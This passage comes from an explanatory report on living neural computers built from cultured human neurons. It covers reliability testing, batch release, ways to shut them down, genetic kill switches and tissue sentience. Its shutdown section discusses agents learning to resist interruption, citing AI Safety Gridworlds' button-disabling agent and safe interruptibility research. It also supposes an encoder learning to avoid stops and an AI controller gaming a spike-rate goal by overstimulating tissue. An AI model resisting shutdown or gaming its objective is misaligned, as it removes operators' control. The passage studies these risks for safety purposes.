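One culture would need 10 to 17 days of continuous testing, or 6% to 9% of the CL1's advertised maximum of six months. The upper figure may be too low because, before each game, the software measured the culture's spontaneous activity for the time 60 interactions take. At the faster setting, this measurement could fit exactly into the two-minute rest, but at the slower one it would take at least four minutes, and the total would rise to 500 hours, or about 21 days.

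The operator could cut the test to between 150 and 200 hours by leaving out the feedback. This makes sense if the culture will also work without feedback in use. If it will keep receiving feedback, the test would leave out one of the things most likely to change its behaviour.

An ordinary computer could play 3,000 such games with a small artificial network in minutes, and using more computers would shorten the time further. Tissue can't run faster because its cells need time to respond and because the encoder puts information into the timing of the pulses. The slowest signal in the best settings was four pulses a second, so the culture received eight pulses in a two-second response period. In a period a tenth as long, it would receive one at most, and slow signals would be hard to tell from fast ones. Zhou and colleagues tried steps with a response period of only half a second, but none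 of the twelve best settings used less than two seconds. Warming the tissue would speed up its chemistry a little, but it would also change the responses and could soon kill the cells.

The assumption that trials are independent is a bigger problem than the time they take. Zhou and colleagues' best cultures improved over their five games, so those games did not all test the same system. Longer rests between trials might reduce the influence of one trial on the next, but the tissue would age during the testing. With rests of 45 minutes, about as long as the cart-pole organoids took to lose their training, 3,000 trials would take 100 days or more.

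If a culture's failure rate rises and falls during the test, 3,000 successes still put an upper limit on its average over that period, but they are weak evidence about the following month. The test can also miss failures that come in clusters. Suppose a culture spends one day in every 30 in a bad state, in which it fails a tenth of its trials. Its average failure rate is 1 in 300, more than three times the limit of 1 in 1,000, but a ten-day test would miss the bad day about two times in three.

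Testing many cultures at once saves time, since 30 of them could finish the 3,000 trials in 8 to 13 hours, but the result then applies to the batch and not to any one culture. How the operator divides the trials matters a great deal. Suppose one culture in 20 is faulty and fails a tenth of its trials, while the others never fail. The average failure rate is then 1 in 200, five times the limit.

| Cultures tested | Trials on each | Chance of seeing no failures |
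|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 30 | 100 | 21% |
| 60 | 50 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 | About 1 in 3.4 million |

All four tests involve 3,000 trials. Running them all on a single culture gives good evidence about that culture but almost none about the batch. Testing 3,000 cultures once each would show that some are faulty but wouldn't identify most of those, because nine out of ten faulty cultures would pass their only trial.

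### HIVE

Cortical Labs deals with unreliable cultures by using several at once. It presented HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1 units, at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence in Washington in October 2026. According to WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), Kagan said that useful systems can't depend on one culture performing perfectly every time.

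HIVE had two tasks. In one, it had to recognise symbols, and linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%. In the other, it had to guide a character across a grid to a target. These are the scores as a share of the maximum:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-Network | about 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1 units choosing each move together | about 70% |
| Groups of CL1 units, each with its own part of the task | about 80% |

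WATTBA describes the figures as the company's own preliminary results, which apply to this set-up and this one artificial opponent. The headline of Thompson (2026), *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, is much bolder than one such comparison can justify. In Zhou and colleagues' grid game, the DQN had one hidden layer of eight units and reached about 75% of the maximum score when they let it play up to 200 times as many games. If HIVE's game was similar, a DQN with more practice would come close to HIVE's best result.

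The gain in symbol recognition doesn't require cooperation between cells. If seven units each choose between two symbols, are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 96.7% of the time. With more symbols, the wrong votes would split among several answers, so the vote could be right even more often.

Cortical Labs also makes the stronger claim that the units appeared to divide the work among themselves without being taught to, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*. The 80% score can't support this claim, because the researchers assigned the parts in that experiment. To show that specialisation arose in the tissue, the company would have to rule out that the software combining the outputs had learned which unit to rely on for each part of the task. Cortical Labs plans to study how the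 linked cultures pass signals and feedback to one another.

Pooling should make behaviour more reliable when the units fail for unrelated reasons. WATTBA reports that other units make up for one that performs poorly one day, and that the system keeps working if one stops responding. The benefit is much smaller when the units share a cause of failure, such as a bad batch of fluid or an encoder that sends the same pulses for a person and a doorway. Suppose each of seven units fails independently in 1% of trials, and a shared fault makes all of them fail in one trial in 1,000. With a majority vote, independent failures would make the pool fail in only about one trial in three million, but the shared fault would still make it fail in about one in 1,000. The operator would therefore need to run thousands of trials on the whole pool.

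Errors in a pool of cultures can be easier or harder to trace than errors in a single culture, depending on how the cultures are linked. If they all receive the same input and vote, an investigator can log every vote and see which cultures were wrong. Tracing is easier in this case because a culture that starts to disagree with the others gives an early warning. If one culture's output becomes another's input, a change in the first also changes what the second receives, and perhaps what it learns. An investigator might then find that several cultures have changed but not know which changed first.

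A pool's score may also stay at 99% while one unit after another gets worse, until one more failure changes the result of the vote. Operators would need to watch the score of each unit as well as the total. They would also have to replace units that die. If each of the 15 lived for six months and their ages were evenly spread, the operator would replace one about every 12 days. Testing the new unit alone might be enough in a voting pool, but in a pool of linked specialists the operator would have to test the whole system again, and a full test of 3,000 trials could take longer than 12 days.

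### Batch release

Makers of vaccines and other biological medicines have a similar problem, because they use living cells and no two batches are exactly alike. They prepare a bank of frozen cells, test it, and make every batch from it by a fixed process. They then test samples of each batch for identity, purity, sterility and *potency* (whether the product has the intended biological effect). In the European Union, a legally responsible expert has to certify each batch before it goes on sale. For vaccines and blood products, national authorities can also require tests by an official laboratory.

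Testing a few vials from each batch would suit the early stages of making a living neural computer. Zhou and colleagues froze their neurons at three million cells per millilitre, enough for 30 chips at 100,000 cells of each kind, if none died. A manufacturer could thaw the sample vials, check the cells' genes, look for contamination, count the cell types and confirm that enough cells survived. The other vials should be similar because they came from the same well-mixed suspension.

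The comparison with vaccine batches holds only until the cells are seeded. Vials of vaccine from one tank contain the same liquid, so a sample represents the rest, but each culture grows its own network, and training makes it more distinctive still. Medicines made from a patient's own cells are a closer parallel, because manufacturers treat each patient's dose as a separate batch. Testers can use up a small part of that dose to learn about the remainder. But a piece cut from a trained culture wouldn't show how the whole network behaves, so they have to test the culture itself, and the test may change it.

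Approval could therefore come in stages. A manufacturer would release frozen cells batch by batch, and test cultures from several batches to show that its method of growing and training them works. Each trained culture would then need its own acceptance test, with an expiry date. If the manufacturer changed the gel, the cell line or the training software, it would have to show that the new cultures performed as well as the old ones, as drug makers do when they change a process.

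It is less clear who would enforce this. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, no existing regulator's remit clearly covers the creation and use of such tissue in Britain.

The acceptance test would also have to be short. Sixty trials of the length Zhou and colleagues used would take five to eight hours. If the trials were independent and the culture passed them all, the test would rule out a failure rate above about 5%. That is enough to catch a culture that never learned the task, but not one that fails once in 200 trials.

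## What it means to shut the system down

A short acceptance test will miss some rare failures, so an operator has to be able to stop a living neural computer when it fails. Some ways of stopping it take hours or destroy the tissue.

| Way of stopping | Speed | What continues in the tissue | Reversible? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the decoder's output | Milliseconds | Everything, including responses to stimulation | Yes | None at first |
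| Stop the stimulation | Milliseconds, but after-effects can last many minutes | Spontaneous firing and drift | Yes, though the tissue will have changed | Perhaps recent training |
| Silence the neurons | Under a second with light, minutes with drugs | Metabolism and changes in synapses | Usually after a few hours, doubtful after a day | Synapses, and later cells |
| Stop the life support | Hours to days | Weakening activity | Only early on | Connections, then cells |
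| Kill the cells | Minutes, for a flat culture | Nothing | No | Everything the tissue has learned |

### Cutting the output and the input

Disconnecting the decoder's output is the fastest way to stop the system from acting. A program can do this, but a physical relay is safer because it still works when the program has crashed. The operator should also switch off the feedback, because otherwise the software may keep rewarding and correcting the tissue for actions that no longer have any effect.

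Cutting the output doesn't always make a machine safe. A drone whose motors stop receiving commands will fall, so it needs a conventional controller that can take over and land it.

If the operator also stops the stimulation, the neurons keep firing, which is why Zhou and colleagues could measure a baseline of spontaneous activity before each game.

The effects of stimulation can also outlast it. Osaki, Duenki and colleagues (2024), in *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, joined pairs of human organoids by a bundle of axons and made the neurons sensitive to light. They flashed light on the bundle once a second. After 20 minutes of this, the organoids burst more often than before for about another 20 minutes. Five minutes of flashes had no such after-effect. When the team repeated the longer session, the organoids began to follow the flashes sooner than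 the first time, even though their bursting had returned to normal in between. Each experiment used only three or four organoids. Organoids from a second cell line learned to follow the flashes faster but did not keep bursting afterwards.

A living neural computer cannot be paused like a program, which resumes from the instruction where it stopped. The neurons in a disconnected culture keep firing and rewiring, so the culture resumes as a slightly different network. Vitrification stops all change, but nobody has shown that a trained culture would keep its training.

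### Silencing the neurons

Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the channels that neurons use to produce spikes. Lengacher, Lengacher and colleagues (2026) added it to human organoids in *GLUT1-DS Brain Organoids Exhibit Increased Sensitivity*, and firing dropped within minutes and then stopped completely. Drugs that weaken communication between neurons don't always stop them from firing. In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, cultures kept spiking and bursting after researchers blocked one of the main types of excitatory receptor.

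It is unclear how long an operator can safely keep neurons silent. In *The Association between Hypoxia-Induced Low Activity and Apoptosis*, Taxis di Bordonia e Valnigra, Hassink and colleagues (2022) silenced cultured cortical neurons with tetrodotoxin for different lengths of time and then washed it out.

| Time silenced | Cultures | Result after washing out the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5 | Full recovery |
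| 6 hours | 6 | Full recovery |
| 12 hours | 4 | Firing rate recovered, but about 30% fewer electrodes detected activity |
| 24 hours | 4 | No recovery, and many dying cells |

In the 12-hour result, the total firing rate looked normal because the remaining active electrodes recorded more spikes than before. An operator who checked only the total would not have noticed that part of the network had gone quiet.

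Other neurons survived much longer. *Homeostatic plasticity and burst activity* describes hippocampal cultures that fired more than untreated ones after 48 hours of silence. Wise, Greene and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures*, silenced slices of mouse cortex for five or ten days and found no significant cell death. But the slices lost 39% of their excitatory synapses and 55% of their inhibitory ones in five days, and 56% and 73% in ten. When the drug was gone, the neurons fired together in short, seizure-like bursts. Slices silenced for five days had 14.7 bursts a minute, while untreated slices had 1.9 periods of activity a minute. Activity eventually returned to normal levels, but this doesn't mean the old connections came back.

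The type of tissue and its age probably explain some of these differences. An operator can cautiously assume that a few hours of silence are fairly safe for the cells, but anything longer would need testing first on the same kind of culture. Even a few hours may not preserve what the culture has learned, because synapses change even when no neurons fire. *Rewiring of neuronal networks during synaptic silencing* describes such changes under the same drug.

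Light works faster than drugs and leaves nothing to wash out, but the neurons must first carry a gene for a light-sensitive protein. In *Embryonic Cell Grafts in a Culture Model of Spinal Cord Lesion*, yellow light substantially inhibited eight out of ten such neurons. At that rate, it would fail to substantially inhibit about 160,000 neurons in a culture of 800,000. Silencing only part of the tissue can also increase total activity. When Osaki and colleagues used light to block the axons between two organoids, the shared bursts disappeared, but the total number of spikes rose. The bursts returned as soon as the light went off.

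Cooling seems a gentler option, and the structure of neurons tolerates it well. *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable* reports that both sides of synapses in living mouse brains stayed stable through four hours at about 22°C and the rewarming that followed. But cooling is a poor emergency stop because it may increase activity at first. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks*, cooling cultures from 35°C to 29°C set off unusually large bursts of synaptic activity, which declined only as the cold continued.

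### Switching off the life support

Unplugging a CL1 immediately stops its recording equipment, software and life support, because Cortical Labs builds all three into one device. The cells do not stop immediately. *Design and Creation of a Perfusion Circuit for Advanced Long-term Neuromodulation*, an undated Cortical Labs poster by Doherty, Azadi and colleagues, describes keeping neurons alive outside an incubator for more than three to four hours as the field's main challenge.

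Neurons can stay active for longer than that without enough oxygen. In *Hypothermia improves neuronal network recovery* (2024), Voogd, Thijs and colleagues reduced the oxygen around human neurons from 20% to 2% while keeping them warm. Activity declined gradually and took up to 42 hours to disappear. Six hours after the team restored the oxygen, the firing rate was back to 54% of its original level, but bursts across the whole network had recovered to only 29%. Networks that the team kept at 34°C during the shortage did better, but they didn't return to their original state either, since they afterwards burst 1.7 times as often as they had at the start.

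Organoids on FinalSpark's platform have a smaller reserve of fluid. Jordan and colleagues pump 15 microlitres a minute through a chamber that holds 170, replacing the fluid about every 11 minutes. If the pump fails, the organoids have only the fluid left in the chamber.

Cutting the life support stops the tissue slowly and does not reliably preserve it. The electronics and the life support should have separate switches. With only one switch, an operator who suspects a fault must either let the system run or risk losing a culture that took months to grow, and may hesitate too long.

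Killing the cells is relatively simple. Disinfectant kills a flat culture within minutes, but takes longer to reach the middle of an organoid. A chemical fixative also kills the cells but preserves their structure, so investigators could still map the connections. The operator loses whatever the tissue had learned, and may wrong the tissue if it is sentient.

### Why stopping is easy today

A culture can't prevent its own shutdown. It has no muscles and no network connection, and its spikes have no effect outside the dish unless a decoder turns them into commands. It also needs a supply of warm, oxygenated fluid that somebody else controls. If every electronic safeguard failed, the operator could still lift the chip out of the machine.

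Several developments could make stopping harder:

- **Longer life.** Tissue that lives longer gives a mistake more time to do harm, and its owners would be more reluctant to destroy it after years of training. Jordan and colleagues say they can keep organoids alive for years in a shaking incubator, though not on electrodes. *NeuroSuite for Long‐Term Functional and Structural Studies of Air‐Liquid Interface Cerebral Organoids* presents a system that can record from slices of organoid for more than 180 days.

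- **Control of machines.** Researchers have already used commercial platforms to control hardware and robots, according to Schottlender and colleagues, and customers can plug cameras and motors into a CL1. A robot that carries its own battery and life support would be harder to reach than a rack in a data centre.

- **Dependence.** If a factory or hospital relied on a trained culture, stopping it would have costs for people who had nothing to do with the fault. The operator would have no spare copy to start. A conventional backup controller, even a worse one, would make it easier to decide to stop.

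- **Capable software in the loop.** A capable AI agent that ran experiments, as a language model already does on FinalSpark's platform, might have access to the pumps and the decoder, so the operator would need a way to stop the agent that didn't pass through any system it could control.

### Genetic safety switches

Doctors who treat patients with living cells face a harder shutdown problem, because they can't remove the cells afterward. Some therapies therefore add a gene that makes the cells destroy themselves when the patient takes a particular drug. The best-known switch of this kind, inducible caspase-9, is a modified form of a protein that cells already use to start their own death. The drug activates the modified proteins by joining them in pairs.

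In 2011 Antonio Di Stasi and colleagues reported using this switch in four patients whose donated immune cells had begun to attack their bodies. One dose removed more than 90% of the modified cells within 30 minutes, and the attacks ended. That is an excellent medical result, but in a culture of 800,000 neurons, killing 90% would leave 80,000 alive, and killing 99.9% would still leave 800.

In 2020 Renata Martin and colleagues used a similar switch to reduce the number of unspecialised stem cells more than a millionfold. They tied the switch to a gene that is active in those cells but not in neurons, so that mature neurons would survive. An older switch makes cells turn the antiviral drug ganciclovir into a poison, but the poison mainly kills dividing cells, and neurons don't divide.

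Cells can survive because they make too little of the switch protein, or because they have lost or silenced the gene for it. Two different switches would help if they failed for unrelated reasons. If each left 10% of the cells alive, both together would leave 1%. They would help much less if neither switch's drug reached the middle of an organoid.

Disinfectant can kill a culture on a chip, so a genetic switch adds little there. The switch could be useful for tissue sealed inside a robot, where the operator could remotely release the drug that triggers it. But anyone else who gained control of the release could also destroy the tissue.

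### Would tissue resist being switched off?

A learning agent may have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for artificial agents, describes an agent that tries to maximise its total reward and receives zero reward after shutdown. Such an agent does better by preventing shutdown if it expects a positive total from continuing, and by causing shutdown if it expects a negative one. In one environment, the agent can step on a button that disables its own interruption.

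An agent could discover this by planning or by trial and error. To plan, it would have to predict the shutdown, compare the futures with and without it, and know an action that would affect whether it happens. In Zhou and colleagues' food-finding game, the cultures received no signal about a shutdown, and none of their moves affected one. There is also no evidence that they predicted anything beyond the next few seconds.

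Learning about shutdown by trial and error requires less, but the culture would still need to be interrupted repeatedly, be able to affect how likely the interruptions were, and remember each one until the next. It could not learn from its own death, because that happens only once. Present cultures meet at most some of these conditions, and only if an experimenter arranges them.

An engineer could change this by supplying nutrients according to how well the culture performs. Staying alive would then become part of the task, and the culture would be closer to the self-preserving mortal computers that Ororbia and Friston recommend.

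### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied how to stop a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. If we ignore the time the robot spends walking out, its average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it outside.

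Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as though it would never be interrupted again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour:

π′ = θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

Here π is the agent's normal rule for choosing actions and π_INT is the rule it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I is 1 when the operator calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. At first θ has to be less than 1, because an agent that is always stopped in some situation can never learn what to do there. It rises towards 1 over time. This is awkward for an emergency button, because θ is lowest while the agent is inexperienced, which is when people need the button most.

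Whether the agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward r to the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

In both, s′ is the new situation, Q is the estimated value of taking action a′ there, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, so a forced stop lowers its estimate of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite world that the agent never stops exploring, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

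Nobody can make that change to tissue. As far as anyone knows, synapses respond to the spikes that occurred, not to the best ones that could have occurred, so in this respect tissue looks more like Sarsa. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers switching off an agent's learning whenever someone presses the button, which is easy in software. In tissue, a drug could do this only partly and would take minutes to work.

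In a hybrid system, the software may be a more likely source of resistance to shutdown than the neurons. The encoder in the *Doom* project learns by a policy-gradient method, a type that *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists as not safely interruptible without modification. If stopping the game reduced the encoder's reward, and some stimulation made stops less likely, the encoder could learn to send that stimulation even if the tissue had no goal of its own.

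### Interruptions as training

An interruption could also train tissue to repeat the behaviour that prompted it. In Shahaf and Marom's experiments, stopping the stimulation was the feedback. If an operator cuts the stimulation whenever a culture steers a robot towards a person, the same mechanism might make the culture steer towards people more often. DishBrain gives some reason to doubt this, because silence after a miss did not teach those cultures to miss. Still, it would be safer to cut the decoder's output first and leave the stimulation running for a moment.

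*Enter the Matrix* suggests hiding the interruption by moving the agent into a simulation where it continues to collect rewards. This would be easy to set up for a culture, since the encoder already determines everything the culture receives. But if the simulation rewarded the culture for completing the dangerous movement, it would reinforce the behaviour that made the interruption necessary.

The best evidence that pauses matter comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose cultures scored higher over five short games with two-minute rests than in one long game with the same number of steps. The rests may have helped, but the two arrangements differed in other ways. Different cultures played the two versions, and the decoder measured a new baseline before each short game, so it could adjust to the culture's activity five times instead of once. The games also restarted from a common random seed,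 so the food probably appeared in the same places each time.

Even if the rests caused the whole improvement, this wouldn't show that the cultures sought them, because the cultures could do nothing to bring on or delay a rest. To test for seeking or avoidance, an experimenter could make activity in one region of the array trigger a two-minute rest, and give a second group of cultures rests at the same moments regardless of their own activity. If the region became more active only in the first group, rests would be acting as a reward. If it became less active only in the first group, those cultures would be learning to avoid interruption, and their operators would need to know that before connecting them to any device that moves.

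## When overseeing the tissue might harm it

If a culture learned to avoid a signal, its operators would have to ask whether the signal felt bad. Overseeing tissue that can suffer could make it suffer, since oversight can involve disruptive feedback, ablation, thousands of test trials, and killing cultures that fail. More thorough oversight might therefore do more harm.

The emergency stop mostly avoids this conflict. Cutting the decoder's output halts the machine without changing the tissue, so nobody has to weigh the tissue's welfare before stopping a dangerous robot. Decisions about training, testing, investigation and disposal are harder, and they depend on how likely it is that the tissue can feel anything.

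### What present tissue lacks

According to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the Asilomar Conference's summary of its November 2025 meeting, present organoids are unlikely to be sentient. They lack connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and these connections seem essential for consciousness in mammals. They also have no sense organs, no muscles and no internal conditions, such as body temperature, to regulate.

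Some of these reasons are weaker for a living neural computer than for an organoid alone in a dish. The encoder acts as an artificial sense, and the decoder gives the tissue a way to affect its surroundings. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists this kind of connection among the factors that might make sentience more likely. It also describes an assembloid, made of several joined organoids, that combines sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical tissue for studying how touch and pain signals reach the brain, but a flat layer of cortical neurons has no such pathway.

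The Asilomar report also cautions that scientists increasingly regard honeybees as possibly sentient, although a bee's brain has fewer neurons than some complex organoids, which can contain one to two million. The comparison shows that small size doesn't rule out sentience. It doesn't show that an organoid with as many neurons as a bee is close to sentience, because a bee's brain is highly organised and neuron counts are a poor guide. Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that the human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, yet people born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement but can otherwise develop normally.

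Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks people can act sensibly without agreeing on a theory. He identifies five positions that deserve to be taken seriously, from strictest to most permissive:

1. Sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It needs the neocortex, which only mammals have.
3. It needs the neocortex in mammals, but other structures can do the same job, as in birds.
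4. It needs only deeper structures around the midbrain, which all vertebrates have.
5. Other structures can do the midbrain's job too, as in insects.

A system is a *sentience candidate* if at least one reasonable, evidence-based position implies that it is sentient. Birch proposes that everyone accept a "brainstem rule", under which tissue becomes a candidate if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Today's organoids don't have one, and there is wide agreement that a person whose brain has died, brainstem included, feels nothing. Under the rule, a working brainstem is sufficient for candidacy, but it may not be necessary, because electronics might someday keep a large cortical organoid in a wakeful state without one.

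*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* mentions several more permissive theories, under which even existing organoids would be conscious. Birch notes that under the full version of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another, even kidney organoids would have some form of consciousness. But a being could be conscious in this sense without having any pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and it is unclear how anyone could harm such a being.

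The Nuffield Council judged in 2026 that neural organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience, though future ones might acquire it. It found no agreement on which features of anatomy or activity would reveal sentience. For example, researchers have recorded rhythmic activity in organoids, but similar rhythms occur in the brains of animals from flies to humans. The evidence makes suffering very unlikely in the flat cultures used in today's machines.

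### Why trained behaviour says little

Scientists face a similar problem with animals very unlike us. In 2021 Birch and others assessed octopuses, crabs and their relatives against eight criteria for sentience. Some concerned the nervous system and others behaviour, such as whether an injured animal seeks out a painkiller. Their review influenced the British government's decision to legally recognise these animals as sentient.

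Such behaviour is informative in a crab because nobody trained the crab to produce it, but in a living neural computer the experimenter chooses the behaviour. If the experimenter labels one region of the array "retreat" and trains a culture to activate it whenever a simulated robot is damaged, the robot will appear to avoid injury. If the experimenter relabelled the regions, the same spikes would make the robot approach the source of the damage. The software, rather than the tissue, may also have learned the behaviour.

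Learning is not good evidence either. Talavera and Ulmann report the view that neither learning nor complex activity is by itself a sign of consciousness. The DishBrain team made a related point by citing people with *blindsight*, who have damage to the visual cortex and can respond correctly to objects they say they can't see.

An experimenter could instead look for a preference that nobody had trained. For example, activity in one region could end a burst of random pulses, with no other reward. But stimulation avoidance, which requires no feeling, could produce the same result.

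### What neural markers would measure

Doctors have a related problem with patients who can't respond, and some use measures of brain activity. Milford and colleagues consider whether the best known, the perturbational complexity index, would work on DishBrain. A doctor stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and records which areas respond and when. Software turns the response into a table of zeros and ones, then compresses it:

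PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

Here L is the number of entries in the table, c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression program finds, and H measures how evenly the table is divided between zeros and ones. The score is low when the response stays in one place or every area does the same thing, and high when many areas respond in different ways. It is typically high in people who are awake and low during deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

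Milford and colleagues expect DishBrain's network to be too small to score highly on the index. They add that nobody would know what a score meant, since even human infants score differently from adults. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* raises a more general objection, that nearly all the credible theories rest on data from adults who can describe their experience. To calibrate the index for organoids, researchers would need tissue they already knew to be sentient.

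A builder who selected cultures for reservoir computing might also end up with a high index for reasons unrelated to feeling, because this kind of computing works best when tissue responds to inputs in rich and varied ways.

Zhou, Lei and Han (2025), in *Charting bioethical frontiers*, propose closer ethical review when strong oscillations between 60 and 100 hertz stay synchronised across an organoid for more than about three seconds. They warn that organoid recordings are noisy and prone to false positives, so they would also want supporting evidence, such as complex synapses and gene activity typical of mature neurons. That evidence would make it more certain that the tissue was mature, but not that it felt anything. Designers of living neural computers often use 100-hertz pulses as a reward, so a monitor would have to distinguish the tissue's own oscillations from those pulses.

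Testing for sentience could itself cause harm. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, argues that if organoids could be conscious, nobody should experiment on them to study consciousness. *‘Consciousnessoids’* considers using organoids from other primates instead but concedes that they might suffer too. Recording spontaneous activity would be gentler than sending test pulses. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, present complexity measures that work without a pulse, though they would need the same calibration.

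### Restrict, monitor or look elsewhere

Some critics want an immediate moratorium on using human neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure, with research continuing under regulation. They call the industry they fear "brain farming". They accept that today's machines are probably not sentience candidates, but they argue that each new data centre adds investors whose returns depend on the tissue not mattering morally. Evidence of sentience would then arrive just when acting on it was most expensive. Their main precedent is factory farming, which continues even though most people accept that animals suffer.

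Participants at the Asilomar meeting warned against premature prohibition. They argued that speculation is a weak basis for a ban when nobody knows which capacities organoids might develop, though it is just as hard to be confident that nothing troubling will emerge. Birch adds that too much caution about organoids could prolong experiments on animals, many of which are clearly sentient. It would also be hard to separate commerce from research, since many customers who rent neurons are scientists. The argument about incentives still holds, but it also supports a milder measure. Companies could commit now, while it costs them little, to stop selling any type of tissue that later becomes a sentience candidate.

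Other people favour monitoring. At Asilomar, they proposed comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are better understood, and tracking signs such as sustained oscillations or representations of internal states. They also wanted to set in advance the combinations of size, complexity and function that would trigger a mandatory ethical review. The Nuffield Council recommends a similar framework for identifying sentience candidates, and Patel and colleagues call for guidelines that get stricter as systems become more complex.

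Nobody can measure sentience, but a trigger only has to start a review, so it can rely on cruder signs. A committee can check whether tissue contains a brainstem, or a thalamus connected to a cortex. For a living neural computer, sensible triggers might also include skills that last for weeks and a life-support system that supplies nutrients according to performance. A false alarm would mean some extra time and paperwork. If the alarm seemed justified, Birch suggests either a moratorium on that type of tissue or weighing harms against benefits, as animal researchers already have to do.

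Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, think this subject gets too much attention. They sort the risks of combining organoids with AI into those already seen in similar settings, those that are credible but not yet seen, and those that are only possible. The first group includes contaminated cell lines, large differences between batches and biased algorithms. Sentience is in the last, with "no evidence for or against". *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* supports their complaint. In its sample of press articles, 61% discussed artificial consciousness, 5% ownership and 2% animal experiments.

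Their most interesting argument compares organoids with brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients. This tissue can be larger than an organoid, is mature and well organised, and may have stored memories, yet researchers generally treat it as unconscious. If it doesn't worry us, it seems odd to worry about a less developed organoid. One reply is that researchers assume the tissue is unconscious by convention, and nobody has tested the assumption. Another is that they don't usually put a surgical sample in a closed loop and train it for months.

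*Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing concerns too early. On 18 October 2022, a group of ethicists and scientists argued that regulators shouldn't worry about "human-like" consciousness in animals that receive human organoids, partly because the organoids lack the right size and structure. Six days earlier, another team had shown for the first time that transplanted human organoids could become a working part of an animal's brain. The evidence was changing as the group published, though they may still have been right, since integration isn't the same as human-like thought.

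Harris and colleagues call the usual arguments against organoid consciousness, such as the lack of a body, too simplistic, and would take the possibility seriously if several independent indicators pointed to it. They also describe a more immediate problem that matters for welfare. An electrical pulse leaves a trace in the recording that looks like a large spike, so an AI controller told to increase the spike rate could just stimulate the tissue repeatedly. This abnormal stimulation might even cause seizures. A cap on total stimulation would prevent this engineering failure, and would also protect the tissue if it could suffer.

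### Making oversight gentler

Animal researchers have a rule for reducing harm: replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine the methods. Overseers could apply it to tissue.

| Tool | Gentler version | Cost in information or control |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive feedback | Silence, or regular pulses only | The culture may not learn |
| Test trials with feedback | The same trials without it | No evidence of how feedback changes the culture during use |
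| Batch test on 59 cultures | Batch test on 29 | A clean result shows that 90% are good instead of 95%, with the same confidence |
| Ablation | Temporary silencing, or ablation in a digital model | Some neurons stay active, or the model may be wrong |
| Disposal by cutting life support | Silencing with a drug, then a fixative | Very little, if recording is finished |

Feedback is the hardest to replace, because DishBrain's cultures didn't improve when silence followed a miss. It is also unclear which signal would be gentler. Milford and colleagues worry that unpredictable pulses are unpleasant, partly because of Mark Solms's work. But Birch places Solms among the theorists who give the midbrain a central role, and a cortical culture has no midbrain. If cultures avoid stimulation in general, regular pulses might be unpleasant too. Silence might not be kind either. Koplin and Savulescu (2020)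 point out in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that the brain has no pain receptors of its own, so an organoid might be unable to feel pain but might still suffer from sensory deprivation.

Leaving feedback out of tests is easier and spares the culture a lot of stimulation. Suppose a 3,000-game test of the food-finding task has 30 steps per game, and half the steps go wrong. At four to eight seconds of feedback per wrong step, leaving feedback out would spare the culture 50 to 100 hours of random pulses. Operators whose system will keep receiving feedback in use would still need some trials that include it.

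Evaluators can also use fewer cultures without weakening the test. If a batch has to pass 59 tests in a row, they can stop as soon as one culture fails. If one culture in five were faulty, they would test five on average. They would learn less about how bad the batch was, but they wouldn't need to know that to reject it.

Gentler disposal would take little extra effort. An operator could finish recording, silence the neurons with tetrodotoxin, confirm that the electrodes no longer detected spikes, and then add a fixative, instead of letting the neurons' activity fade over hours. This should prevent suffering during disposal if experience depends on spikes, as most neuroscientific theories imply. It would not address the objection that killing a sentient being is wrong even when it is painless.

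While the evidence for sentience is so weak, shortening a safety test for a machine that works near people would be a mistake. Measures that take almost no effort, such as stopping a failed batch test early and silencing tissue before disposal, are worth adopting now. If a type of tissue became a sentience candidate, an operator might have to give up uses that require thousands of disruptive trials.

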